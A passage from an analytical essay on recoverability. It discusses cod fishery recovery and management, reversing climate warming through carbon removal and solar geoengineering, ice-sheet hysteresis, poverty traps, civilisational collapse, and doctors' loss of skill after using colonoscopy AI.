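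The model fit the northern cod data very closely, but temperature had no detectable effect, and the coefficient for fishing has the wrong sign for a causal explanation. In the model, more fishing goes with more cod, probably because boats caught a lot of cod while there were many and stopped once there were few. So the model describes the history of this stock well without explaining it. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, which applies the same method to cod in the western Baltic, acknowledges that alternative stable states are generally hard to demonstrate from field data alone.

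If a second stable state kept some cod stocks low, it did not always do so permanently. *Resilience assessment in complex natural systems* reports that cod in the northeast Arctic switched from a low to a high biomass around 2009, after fishing decreased and the water warmed. Northern cod may now be making a similar switch.

Canada could stop most of the fishing but could not supply the capelin or warm the sea. A richer government managing the same waters would probably have waited nearly as long for the cod to recover. In this respect, northern cod support the system view that the main obstacle lay in the ocean rather than in the agent.

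### Knowledge, authority and money

Stopping the fishing was still necessary, and agents differ greatly in their ability to do it. They need a rough estimate of how many fish there are, authority over the people catching them, and a way to survive the loss of income while the stock grows. Lacking any one of these can cause them to fail.

Canada's history shows that protecting a cod stock requires both authority over fishing and accurate knowledge of the stock. In 1968, Canada had no authority over foreign trawlers on most of the fishing grounds, so even perfect surveys would not have let it protect the cod. By the 1980s it had the authority, but its scientists overestimated the stock, partly because trawlers kept finding the remaining cod in dense groups. The government therefore set quotas much too high. The fisheries department later cut its 2022 estimate nearly in half, which suggests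 that inaccurate estimates are still the main weakness.

The cod moratorium "gutted" Newfoundland's economy, according to ABC News' *Canada ends cod moratorium in Newfoundland after more than 30 years*, and changed the province's small communities. The federal government could pay income support from taxes raised across the country. A fishing village that had closed its own waters would have had no such source of money, and would have become less able to keep them closed as people left.

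Even a profitable recovery can be unaffordable for the people who have to begin it. In *Regulating Biological Resources*, Frank and Oremus (2025) estimate that at least 69% of the American stocks that managers had rebuilt were worth more over the long run than they would have been without rebuilding. But the losses come first, and although a government can borrow to cover them, an owner with payments due on a boat may go bankrupt before the larger catches arrive.

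### Ten fleets and one stock

A coastal state may be able to restore a stock that a group of competing fleets cannot, even if the fleets together have more boats, more money and the same scientific advice. An invented example shows why. Suppose a stock could reach 1,000,000 tonnes in an unfished sea but now stands at 100,000. In the standard growth model, with a growth rate of 0.4 a year, it adds

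0.4 × 100,000 × (1 − 100,000/1,000,000) = 36,000 tonnes a year.

Ten fleets each catch 3,600 tonnes a year, which keeps the stock at its current size. A state that controlled all the fishing could close it, and in about five and a half years the stock would reach 500,000 tonnes, the size at which it grows fastest. The state could then allow a catch of 100,000 tonnes a year. The increase would make up for the catch lost during the closure in about three more years.

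If one fleet stopped and the other nine did not react, the stock would still reach 500,000 tonnes, but it would take about 13 years. However, if each of the nine caught only 400 tonnes more a year, together they would take everything the first fleet had left. The stock would stay at 100,000 tonnes, and the first fleet would have given up its income for nothing. The others have a reason to do this, because a competitor may catch any fish that a fleet spares. Frank and Oremus give the standard economic result that, in a fishery anyone may enter, fishing expands until nobody makes a profit and the stock ends up below its most productive size.

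In both cases, the fish can recover only if the total catch is well below 36,000 tonnes. But one fleet among ten cannot tell from this requirement alone what its own restraint will achieve, because that depends on what the others do. The ten fleets could become an agent capable of restoring the stock if they agreed on shares of the catch and could detect and punish cheating. A group can lack this capability to coordinate even when its members have all the others that recovery requires.

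Bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean show that a group of countries can acquire the ability to bring a stock back. An international commission sets the catch limits. *Impact of stock health on fish prices* lists Spain and France as each holding about 17% of the 2019 quota, with smaller shares for Italy, Morocco, Japan, Tunisia, Libya, Turkey and others. The stock had seemed headed for collapse, but *Resilience and Recovery of Overexploited Marine Populations* (Neubauer and colleagues, 2013) reports that lower fishing pressure appeared to have reversed the trend. The 2019 quota was about 32,000 tonnes, well above the 20,434 tonnes caught in 2016.

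The number of parties managing a fishery is by itself a poor guide to whether it will recover. Norway and Russia share the northeast Arctic cod, which recovered, while northern cod collapsed when Canada controlled nearly all of the fishery. A single authority avoids the problem of competing fleets, but it can still set the wrong quota.

### How much of the recovery is the manager's doing

The broadest study of recovery times suggests that the condition of the stock matters a great deal. Neubauer and colleagues examined 184 episodes in which one of 153 fish or shellfish stocks fell below half of B<sub>MSY</sub>, and modelled how long each took to return to B<sub>MSY</sub>. For an average stock that had not fallen too far, the median predicted time without fishing was 5 years, and the middle half of the predictions ran from 3 to 10 years. Fishing at the rate that gives the largest sustainable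 catch raised the median to 8 years and increased the uncertainty even more, with the middle half running from 5 to 27 years.

Stocks that had fallen below a fifth of B<sub>MSY</sub> recovered more slowly and less predictably. Atlantic halibut off New England had been at about 1% of B<sub>MSY</sub> for roughly a century before rebuilding began, so its prospects were poor. The median predicted recovery time for some collapsed cod stocks was about ten years. Northern cod have taken more than three times as long and are only now approaching B<sub>MSY</sub>.

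Stocks with more than 50 years of moderate overfishing before depletion tended to recover faster than stocks depleted in under 30 years. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that fish under steady fishing pressure come to mature earlier, which helps the population grow. Only fishing that was both very intense and prolonged appeared to weaken recovery, and few stocks in the data had experienced it.

Many of the stocks that had apparently failed to recover were still being fished too heavily to tell whether they could. Of the 62 stocks that remained depleted, only 23% were being fished below the rate that produces the largest sustainable catch.

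Comparisons between regions suggest that management has a large effect on fish stocks. Hilborn and colleagues (2020), in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, gathered trends for scientifically assessed stocks that make up half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached their targets. In regions with less developed management, boats caught three times as large a share of the fish each year, and stocks were half as abundant. The study's database covers 882 populations but, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), includes very little from Africa and Asia.

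Stocks vary a lot around these averages. Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021), in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, recalculated the global trend in ten plausible ways, such as giving every stock equal weight or weighting large stocks more heavily. In four of the ten, stocks had not yet recovered on average. Up to 48% of individual stocks were below their biomass targets. This weakens the claim of a general recovery more than it weakens the contrast between regions.

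A different problem with that contrast is that well-managed regions are also rich. Melnychuk, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *Fisheries management impacts on target species status*, surveyed fishery experts on 28 countries and scored each country's management from 0 to 1. Income per person was the strongest predictor of the score, which rose from 0.42 at the lowest incomes to 0.83 at the highest. Some of this presumably reflects real capability, since rich countries can pay for surveys, patrols and aid to idle crews. But poorer countries more often fish in tropical waters, where boats catch many species at once and any manager would find it harder to protect just one. The experts also mostly rated the country they worked in, and may have been too kind or too harsh.

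Comparing rich places with each other removes much of this difficulty. In 1996 Congress required American managers to rebuild overfished stocks, normally within ten years. The European Union had similar fisheries but no comparable rule until 2013. Frank and Oremus compared American and European stocks that fell below the scientific threshold for overfishing between 1990 and 2016. Biomass in the American stocks under rebuilding plans rose by 52% relative to the European ones. They also found that depleted American stocks kept shrinking before the 1996 law but grew after it, and that their biomass more than doubled relative to the earlier pattern. The underlying growth rates of the American and European stocks did not differ detectably, so a chance improvement in ocean conditions is unlikely to explain the recovery.

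This is the best evidence that managers make a difference, though it does not show which capability was responsible. Several countries share many of the European stocks, so the difficulty of agreeing could account for some of the 52%. The law also required American managers to act, though most of them could already have cut catches. Making managers use an option they already had changes whether the fish recover, but not whether they were recoverable, because recoverability depends on the policies available to an agent, not on the one it chooses.

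The effect of biology on recovery is clearest when the manager stays the same. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* examined several North Sea species after the European Union reformed its fishing rules. Every species studied except cod responded to lower fishing pressure. The same authorities restored some stocks but not cod, with the same budget and under the same reform.

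Managers can also differ in how well they enforce the same law. Under the American law, Frank and Oremus found stronger recoveries where fishers kept to the catch limits. New England fishers often exceeded the limits, and many distrusted the managers. This suggests that legal authority does less to help fisheries recover when fishers don't obey it. But New England's waters have also warmed rapidly, which may have slowed recovery there.

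## Climate change, natural recovery and carbon removal

A fisheries manager can close a fishery but can't cool the sea. Whether ocean warming is recoverable by anyone depends partly on how climate scientists define recovery. Some count only what nature would do unaided, and others include what people might do deliberately.

In its Sixth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judges whether a change is irreversible by comparing the time that recovery "due to natural processes" would take with the time scale of interest. Its Fifth Assessment Report compared the recovery time with the time the disturbance took, according to the glossary entries that Buhr and colleagues reproduce. Warming from carbon dioxide is plainly irreversible by the older test, because people caused it in less than two centuries and it will last for thousands of years. By the newer test,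 it is irreversible for someone planning for the next century but not for a geologist studying changes over millions of years. Neither test includes anything people might do to speed up the recovery.

The IPCC's definition leaves people out, which makes it useful to a government that wants to know what simply stopping an emission will achieve. Methane breaks down in the air in about a decade, so the warming it causes fades once emissions fall. But The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal (2026), an international assessment, explains that carbon dioxide emissions keep temperatures elevated for millennia.

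The IPCC doesn't always keep to its own definition of irreversibility. Its *AR6 SYR Longer Report* (2023), which summarises the Sixth Assessment, discusses overshoot, in which warming exceeds a chosen limit before falling back below it. The report concludes that people could reverse the excess warming by achieving net negative emissions, which means removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. Under the glossary definition, the same excess is irreversible on the scale of a century. Both statements can be true because only the first assumes human intervention.

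In *Emit now, mitigate later?*, Schwinger, Asaadi and colleagues (2022) include carbon removal in their definition of reversibility. They compare simulated worlds that end up with the same total emissions. In the reference world, people emit 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon and then stop, and warming reaches about 1.7°C. In the others, people emit more and later remove the excess. A feature of the climate counts as reversible if its average state after the overshoot is within the natural variability of the reference world. Because the reference world is itself about 1.7°C warmer, somebody who wanted the climate of 1850 back would not consider a return to it a recovery.

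The climate scientist Tim Lenton adds a caution to his definition, which Buhr and colleagues also quote: "Reversibility in principle does not mean that changes will be reversible in practice." For global temperature, reversibility in practice depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide somebody can remove each year.

### What it takes to undo a tenth of a degree

Emitting 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If removal cools it at the same rate, undoing 0.1°C takes 0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000, or about 220 billion tonnes. The IPCC gives the same best estimate, with a likely range of 160 to 370 billion tonnes. The time this takes depends on the rate of removal:

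| Net removal (billion tonnes a year) | Years to undo 0.1°C, best estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 80–185 |
| 5 | 44 | 32–74 |
| 10 | 22 | 16–37 |

The calculation assumes that the climate responds to removal as it does to emissions, only in the opposite direction. The simulations by Schwinger and colleagues support this for average surface temperature. But Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, warn that simple climate models are poorly constrained for net removal, because suitable data on the climate's response to it are lacking.

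The figures in the table are for net removal, but the world still emits far more carbon dioxide than it removes. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in the executive summary of the removal assessment, put current removal at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or 5% of gross carbon dioxide emissions. Gross emissions are therefore about 44 billion tonnes a year and net emissions about 42 billion, enough to add another 0.1°C roughly every five years. Current removal slows warming slightly but does not reverse it. If people stopped emitting and kept removing 2.2 billion tonnes a year, they would undo 0.1°C of warming in a century.

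Cooling would also be expensive. According to Edwards and colleagues, cost estimates run from less than $10 to more than $1,000 a tonne, and for most methods the upper estimates exceed $200. At $200 a tonne, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would cost $2 trillion annually, close to Canada's yearly economic output, and it would take 22 years at that rate to lower the temperature by a tenth of a degree.

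### Who removes carbon today

Trees do nearly all carbon removal. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that new and regrowing forests removed an average of 2,200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between 2014 and 2023, with models ranging from 1,800 to 2,600 million. China, the United States, the European Union, Brazil and Russia accounted for 55% of this. The total has been fairly stable since the mid-2010s. The true figure is probably lower because the models leave out fires and other natural disturbances.

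Newer methods removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, about a thousandth as much. Biochar, a kind of charcoal that keeps the carbon in plant material from returning to the air, provided 1.46 million. Another 0.51 million came from three American plants that make fuel from crops and pump the resulting carbon dioxide underground. The largest of these had stopped injecting for eleven months after operators detected fluid moving in the storage reservoir. The 2.04 million total overstates removal in 2025, because 0.97 million of it was carbon that trees had taken from the air in earlier years and producers had moved into a different store.

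If the new methods had to do the work alone, at their 2025 rate they would need about 108,000 years to undo 0.1°C.

The new carbon removal methods are growing, though, by an average of 36% a year from 2020 to 2025, according to Smith and colleagues. If that continued, they would remove 10 billion tonnes a year by the early 2050s. But between 2023 and 2025 the rate was only about 21%, which would move the date to around 2070, and few technologies grow at either rate for decades. Projects operating or under construction would bring capacity to 8.4 million tonnes a year by 2030, but in recent years actual growth has been only 20% of what such projections implied.

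Very few buyers fund this growth. Edwards and colleagues find that one company, Microsoft, bought 82% of the credits for removal by newer methods and has recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. In June 2026 the economist Massimo Tavoni said that interest in removal was "much less than just two or three years ago" (Terra Daily, *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists*). He blamed Donald Trump's return to power, and then wars.

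So if warming can be reversed at all, only humanity acting together could do it, and humanity doesn't yet act together. If it did, it might build the capacity to remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. No present government has that capacity, and a low-lying island state could never acquire it. A large country that removed a billion tonnes a year would have the same difficulty as one fishing fleet among ten that stops fishing, because other countries could cancel its effort by emitting a billion tonnes more.

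It is also hard to say when recovery has begun. Smith and colleagues count forest that grows back on abandoned farmland as human removal, even if nobody planted it, because people decided to leave the land unused. They exclude the extra growth that higher carbon dioxide and warmth cause in established forests, but national inventories often include it. Schleussner and colleagues estimate the resulting gap between inventories and scientific models at roughly 4 to 7 billion tonnes a year, so governments could report that the world had reached net zero while climate models still showed net emissions of billions of tonnes. A definition that depends on "natural processes", like the IPCC's, has the same problem.

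### What follows the temperature down

Cooling the planet doesn't restore every part of the climate, and the parts that do come back take different lengths of time.

Schwinger and colleagues simulated six overshoots, each over 400 years. In the simulations, people removed 250, 500 or 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, either immediately after the period of positive emissions or a century later. Except in the most extreme case, several features ended up indistinguishable from the reference world, including surface temperature, the acidity of surface water, plant growth on land and in the sea, and the area of permafrost, or permanently frozen ground. The carbon that had escaped from the permafrost did not return, and the deep ocean's temperature, acidity and oxygen levels remained altered. The results showed no sign of a tipping point. Schwinger and colleagues conclude that the main problem with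 relying on removal may be the damage people suffer during the overshoot.

This is encouraging, but the simulations remove an enormous amount of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so even the smallest simulated overshoot requires net removal of about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for a century. The simulations also assume that none of the removed carbon leaks back, and the model produces less warming than most models for a given amount of emissions.

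Arctic sea ice appears to be among the quickest parts of the climate system to recover. In earlier simulations cited by Schwinger and colleagues, it grew back soon after the surface cooled. There may be local exceptions. In *EC-Earth3*, another climate model, the Labrador Sea may stay free of ice in winter even after carbon dioxide has fallen, according to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic* (2025).

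That paper is mainly about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Fresh water from melting ice can weaken it by making the surface water too light to sink. In one experiment, added meltwater had weakened the circulation by 2.7 million cubic metres per second. The researchers then switched the meltwater off but kept the climate warm. After 200 years the shortfall was down to 0.7 million, a recovery of about three-quarters. In other runs they lowered carbon dioxide as well, and the weakening caused by greenhouse gases also reversed.

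The researchers could stop the meltwater by changing the model's code. Outside the model, the only way to stop Greenland from melting is to cool it, which brings back all the difficulties of removing carbon. The experiment is good evidence that, at least in one model, this circulation can recover once the causes of its disruption are gone, but it is no evidence that anyone can remove them.

Regional recovery can also lag far behind the global average. In one of the models Schleussner and colleagues examined, the Atlantic overturning circulation recovered about a century after peak warming. In another, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a time during the overshoot and then warmed again. A farmer in Ireland could therefore see the local climate move away from its earlier state while the global average was recovering. The simulations left out extra meltwater from Greenland,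 which might suppress the circulation's recovery.

### Ice sheets and sea level

Ice sheets show the strongest hysteresis. The top of a thick ice sheet sits high up in cold air. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. If the climate then cools, new ice has to start at low altitude, where the air is still too warm for it to survive. In much of West Antarctica the ice also rests on ground below sea level, and where that ground slopes downwards inland, a retreat can keep itself going.

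In *The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet*, Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues (2020) used a computer model to study how the ice sheet responds to warming and then to cooling. They raised the global temperature by one degree every 10,000 years, slowly enough for the ice to keep up reasonably well, and held it at fixed levels until the ice stopped changing. Then they lowered the temperature again. At around 2°C above pre-industrial levels, part of West Antarctica was committed to collapse. Between 6 and 9°C, Antarctica lost more than 70% of its ice, which would raise sea level by over 40 metres.

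As temperatures fell again, the West Antarctic ice did not regain its present extent until the world was at least 1°C colder than before industrialisation. By the rule of 220 billion tonnes per tenth of a degree, cooling from 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level to 1°C below it would require removing 5,500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly twice what people have emitted since 1850. The rule probably doesn't hold over such a large temperature change, but it gives an idea of the scale.

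Whether Antarctica recovers also depends on what counts as recovery. Once the model had settled at pre-industrial temperatures, Antarctica had regained nearly all of its original ice volume, though the ice lay in different places. People in coastal cities might accept that as recovery, because the sea would be close to its old level. Someone who wanted the West Antarctic ice sheet itself back would need the extra degree of cooling. Either recovery would take thousands of years.

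Garbe and colleagues acknowledge that the West Antarctic threshold is very sensitive to the model's settings, and they leave out several interactions between the ice and the ocean. One of these may add more hysteresis. *Bistability of ice-shelf cavity circulation and melt under coastal polynya forcing* (2026) simulates the water beneath a floating ice shelf, where circulation can be in either a cold or a warm regime. Polynyas, areas of open water where new sea ice keeps forming, influence which regime prevails. When the researchers strengthened this influence and then weakened it, melting followed a different path on the way back. They call the transitions irreversible, which fits Lenton's use of the word, but hysteresis alone would not meet Gordon's stricter definition.

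Greenland's ice sheet has better prospects, provided that people act in time. In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues (2023) place the threshold for abrupt ice loss between 1.7 and 2.3°C of warming. They found that even after a much higher peak, people could avoid most of the loss by bringing warming below 1.5°C within a few centuries.

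With that deadline, whether the ice survives depends on how fast carbon dioxide is removed. Suppose warming peaks at 2.3°C and emissions then stop. Cooling by 0.8°C, to 1.5°C, would require removing about 1,760 billion tonnes. An alliance of countries that removed 10 billion tonnes a year would finish in 176 years, probably soon enough. One that removed 2.2 billion a year, today's rate, would need 800 years, by which time much of the ice might be gone. The ice sheet and its threshold are the same in both cases. After a peak of 6°C, the first alliance would also be too slow, because it would need 990 years.

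A slow agent also has more to remove. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that each century of overshoot adds about 0.02°C by 2300 through carbon released from permafrost and peat. Undoing that warming means removing another 44 billion tonnes, about a fifth of what an agent removing 2 billion tonnes a year can remove in a century. One can still state the requirement without naming an agent, but only as a schedule that gives the total amount for each speed of removal, not as a single figure. The estimate comes from a particular set of emission pathways, and Schleussner and colleagues caution that longer or more extreme overshoots might behave differently.

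Sea-level rise is the hardest of these changes to reverse. The sea keeps rising for centuries after the air cools because the deep ocean is still warming and the ice is still adjusting. Schleussner and colleagues' central estimate is that each century above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres by 2300, on top of roughly 80 centimetres without any overshoot. Their high-end figures are about three times as large. Gradually lowering the temperature avoids about 40 centimetres of rise compared with staying at the peak, but this limits the damage rather than reversing it. Bochow and colleagues find that even where Greenland's ice sheet survives an overshoot, the sea can temporarily rise by up to several metres.

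A harbour town can't wait for natural recovery or carbon removal. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that a planner would have to look at least 50 years ahead before the prospect of a reversal affected today's decisions, and the European Union's adaptation strategy covers only 30. A rich town will build a sea wall and go on functioning, while a poor town on the same coast may have to move. The rich town may therefore be recoverable in a sense that the coastline is not.

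### Cooling without removing carbon

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, most likely with fine particles that aircraft release in the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world in a similar way, by about half a degree for a year or two. An agent with a fleet of suitable aircraft could probably lower surface temperatures within years, whereas removing carbon would take generations.

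An agent that cooled the planet by dimming the sun would restore only some of what has changed. Sea ice would probably grow back, and less ice would melt at the surface of Greenland, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air and go on acidifying the sea. Dimming the sun also doesn't cancel the effect of greenhouse gases evenly, so rainfall would not return to its earlier pattern, and some regions might do worse than others. Warm water that has already reached the underside of an ice shelf would not leave just because the air above had cooled.

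Some researchers propose using geoengineering only at the peak of a temperature overshoot, an idea known as peak-shaving. Schleussner and colleagues object that this could commit people to both geoengineering and carbon removal for several centuries. To end a programme that masks 0.5°C of warming, people have to remove 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which takes 110 years at 10 billion tonnes a year and 500 years at 2.2 billion.

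The danger in the meantime is that the flights stop. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while the greenhouse gases remain, so most of the masked warming would return over a decade or two. If the programme had been masking a full degree, farmers and forests would face several decades' worth of warming in that time. A programme that masked a tenth of a degree could end with little harm.

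The harm from a sudden stop also depends on whether anyone else could take over the flights. If a war destroyed one country's airfields and another country had aircraft and particles ready, the second country could resume the flights before much of the warming returned. Otherwise, the world would warm while somebody built a new fleet. Having several operators would reduce this risk, but they would have to agree on how much to cool the planet.

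### Whether promised removal delays emission cuts

Many people worry that governments and companies will cut emissions less if they expect to remove the carbon later. Postponing all cuts by ten years at today's net emissions would add about 420 billion tonnes of CO2, or 0.19°C of warming. Removing that much would take 42 years at 10 billion tonnes a year, or 190 years at today's rate of 2.2 billion, so the people who postponed the cuts would mostly not be the ones removing the carbon.

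There is good evidence that climate plans rely on carbon removal capacity that nobody has built. The IPCC reports that modelled pathways which return to 1.5°C after a high overshoot use a median of 360 billion tonnes of net removal by 2100. Companies have announced removals totalling more than 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050, over twice what the world removes now, and Edwards and colleagues consider these announcements hardly credible. This evidence does not show that the companies would have cut emissions more if removal had never been an option.

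Governments have pledged 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year in 2050, compared with 8.75 billion in the most ambitious scenarios compatible with the Paris Agreement. Only about a third of countries mention the newer methods in their mid-century strategies. This suggests that most governments are not using future removal as an excuse for not cutting emissions, since a government doing that could easily promise a lot of removal, and most have promised little. The prospect of removal may still influence officials less directly, because the scenarios they consult already include it, whether or not anyone has pledged it.

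Interest in carbon removal has faded, but Edwards and colleagues note that emissions have continued to grow since the previous edition of their assessment, in 2024. This is weak evidence against the idea that the expectation of removal is the main thing holding back cuts, because two years is a short time and the political changes that Tavoni blames for the loss of interest in removal have probably weakened support for cuts as well. The evidence so far doesn't establish how much the expectation of removal delays cuts, or whether it delays them at all.

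Giving up on carbon removal to keep up the pressure for emission cuts would leave people with no way to correct for stronger warming than expected. Schleussner and colleagues took a single emission pathway designed to keep peak warming close to 1.5°C and ran it 2,237 times, varying how strongly the climate responds. In a quarter of the runs, people needed more than 400 billion tonnes of net removal to return to 1.5°C by 2100, even though they had cut emissions exactly as planned.

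Schleussner and colleagues therefore want governments to cut emissions as fast as possible and to build removal capacity as a reserve. The reserve is useful only if nobody has already used it to offset avoidable emissions. Governments could guard against this by setting separate targets for cuts and removal, so that a promise of future removal can't make up for a missed cut.

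## Changes that weaken those who would have to reverse them

A town needs money to rebuild its harbour after a storm, but much of its money may have come from fees that ships paid to use the harbour. An assessor therefore has to count only the resources the town has left after the storm.

Pols and Romijn point out that after a lasting financial setback, a poor community can no longer afford some repairs that it once could. A harm can therefore become irreversible for the community without becoming any larger.

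### Poverty traps and adaptability

Suppose a village has 15,000 euros in a repair fund, and its irrigation pump costs 12,000 to replace. While the pump works, the village adds 6,000 a year to the fund. Without the pump, the harvest is poor and the village takes out 1,000 a year to buy food. A flood destroys the pump. The villagers buy another at once and have 3,000 left. If a second flood destroys the new pump two years later, the fund is back at 15,000 and they can replace it again. If the second flood comes after one year, they have only 9,000. They can't save the missing 3,000, because without a pump the fund shrinks, and after nine years it is empty.

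The two floods did the same damage, but the villagers could reverse only the first. A lender who offered 3,000 straight after the second flood would solve the problem, and the village could repay the loan within a year. If the lender waited four years, the village would need 7,000. A neighbouring village in the same position that also received 2,500 a year from relatives in the city would add 1,500 a year to its fund and have a pump after two years.

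Economists call this a poverty trap, in which people are too poor to make the investment that would end their poverty. They disagree about how common such traps are, since many poor households save or borrow their way out. A pump costs 12,000 throughout, so someone who takes the system view can list what the repair requires. But predicting who will recover also requires knowing how losing the pump affects each village's income.

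The village lost its adaptability, which Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) define in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* as the capacity of the actors in a system to influence its resilience. The actors can reshape the basins, push the system from one basin to another, or manage influences from larger or smaller scales, such as a national market or a single farm.

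Because these actors belong to the system, one event can damage both the system and their ability to manage it. A drought on a cattle range may kill the grass and allow shrubs to spread, and also bankrupt the ranchers who would have cleared the shrubs.

Walker and colleagues add that a society can be in a bad basin so wide and deep that leaving it is extremely difficult, and that the best course may then be to give up on the old system. In southeastern Zimbabwe, the land had become worse for livestock after decades of ranching. A severe drought in the early 1980s prompted ranchers to remove their cattle and fences and combine their ranches into a few wildlife conservancies for tourism and hunting. They were able to make a living from the land again, though they did not recover the ranches. Presumably they could do this because they still controlled the land, whereas a hired herder did not.

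Managers cannot prevent every loss of resilience, but Walker and colleagues recommend confining losses to small scales. One advantage is that somebody nearby can still help.

### Recovery from the collapse of civilisation

After a global catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that killed most people everywhere, there might be no outsiders to help. The survivors would have to rebuild with whatever means the catastrophe had left them.

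In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. But Ord thinks survivors would probably rebuild. Isolated peoples have founded civilisations at least seven times without an earlier one to learn from. Survivors today would have books and domesticated crops and animals. They would also have ruins full of useful metal, and reforging an old iron railing is much easier than smelting iron from ore.

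Much depends on the number of survivors. If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of today's 8.3 billion people, about 830,000 would remain. Roughly one person in nine now works in farming, so if the deaths fell evenly, about 90,000 survivors would be farmers. But only about eight survivors would have a skill that one person in 100,000 has today, and they would probably be on different continents and unaware of one another. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would take about 710 years to reach a billion, roughly the number alive when Britain was industrialising. At 0.1% a year, still faster than the long-run average before industrialisation, it would take about 7,100 years.

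In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill as much as 99.99% of the population and judged it very unlikely that they would lead directly to extinction within decades. One reason is that a small number of survivors could live on the supplies the dead had left while they learned to produce food. The weak point is the assumption that the catastrophe ends. Years of cold and darkness after a nuclear war could outlast the supplies before anybody could farm again, and a pathogen might go on killing the survivors. A war would also probably kill a larger share of the people in industrial cities, where most engineers live.

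Humanity could also survive a collapse without recovering from it. Haydn Belfield's 2023 chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* treats collapse and recovery separately, and there is less evidence about recovery. Ord's seven civilisations all arose in the unusually stable climate of roughly the past 10,000 years, and industrialisation began independently only once. This doesn't show that industrialising is difficult, since industrialisation spread before anyone else had much time to invent it, but a single case gives us little reason to be confident that it would happen again.

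Fuel is another difficulty. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of that kind of coal. Ord replies that abandoned mines would leave coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. That is true only while those mines still contain coal, which is one reason William MacAskill gives in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for leaving it in the ground. Survivors could also use water power, or charcoal, which some Brazilian ironworks still use. Both would probably support industry on a smaller scale, partly because making charcoal takes a lot of forest.

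No past disaster is a real test of whether civilisation could recover from collapse. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, but left the fields, tools and institutions in place. By some estimates the peoples of the Americas lost about 90% of their population in the century or so after 1492, and their states did not recover, but colonists were seizing their land at the same time. The arguments that people would survive a collapse seem stronger than the arguments that they would rebuild industry, and the arguments that they would do so within a few centuries are weaker still. Anyone who calls civilisation recoverable should therefore state a time limit.

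### Skills that people stop using

Dependence on AI could weaken people even without a catastrophe. If they let an AI system do a task for long enough, they may lose the ability to do it themselves when the system fails, or to notice when it does the task badly.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in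 the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

Something other than dependence on the AI could also explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more of their other patients and performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if something besides dependence had lowered detection both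 with and without the AI. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and those matter most for preventing cancer.

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

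| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, since the Polish study measured their unassisted work while they were still using AI on other days. The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it.

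A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection over three years. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cautions that the study was done at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

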